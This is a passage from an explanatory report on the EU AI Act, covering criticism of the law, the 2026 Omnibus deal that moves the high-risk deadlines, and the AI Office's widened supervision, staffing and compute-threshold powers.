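A broader argument is that the Act holds Europe back. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, by a critic of the law, points out that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and the EU three. It also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, who blames part of the trouble on the "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT appeared. Mazzini's role makes his criticism hard to dismiss. The model counts are weaker evidence, because the gap existed before any GPAI duties applied, though fear of the coming rules may have put some investors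 off.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the Omnibus in May 2026, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). The final law sets new, fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those on high-risk AI inside regulated products. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent.

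The Omnibus left the GPAI dates alone, perhaps partly because the companies' best argument for delay did not apply there. GPAI providers had no finished standards either, but they had the Code and a year in which nobody could fine them. The Code came out so late that their complaint about short notice was reasonable in July 2025, but that complaint was much weaker by August 2026.

The Omnibus would give the AI Office more work. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, the office would oversee many AI systems that are built on GPAI models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. Systems built on a GPAI model would be covered when the same company develops both the model and the system. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the AI Office would supervise both. If a hospital supplier built a diagnostic tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority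 would normally remain responsible for the tool.

This is sensible because national supervision was far from ready: by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to 高. But the change makes the staffing figures harder to interpret. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Hiring people for those tasks does not bring GPAI supervision closer to 160 staff. The delay gives the office more time, since the high-risk duties for its new systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

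Neither Farrell nor Pour Demain is known to have commented on the pause or the Omnibus. In November 2026, other civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission can raise the compute threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, so companies that want lighter rules for GPAI models may not need another Omnibus. Each increase would leave the AI Office with fewer models to examine closely, which could appeal to an office short of staff.
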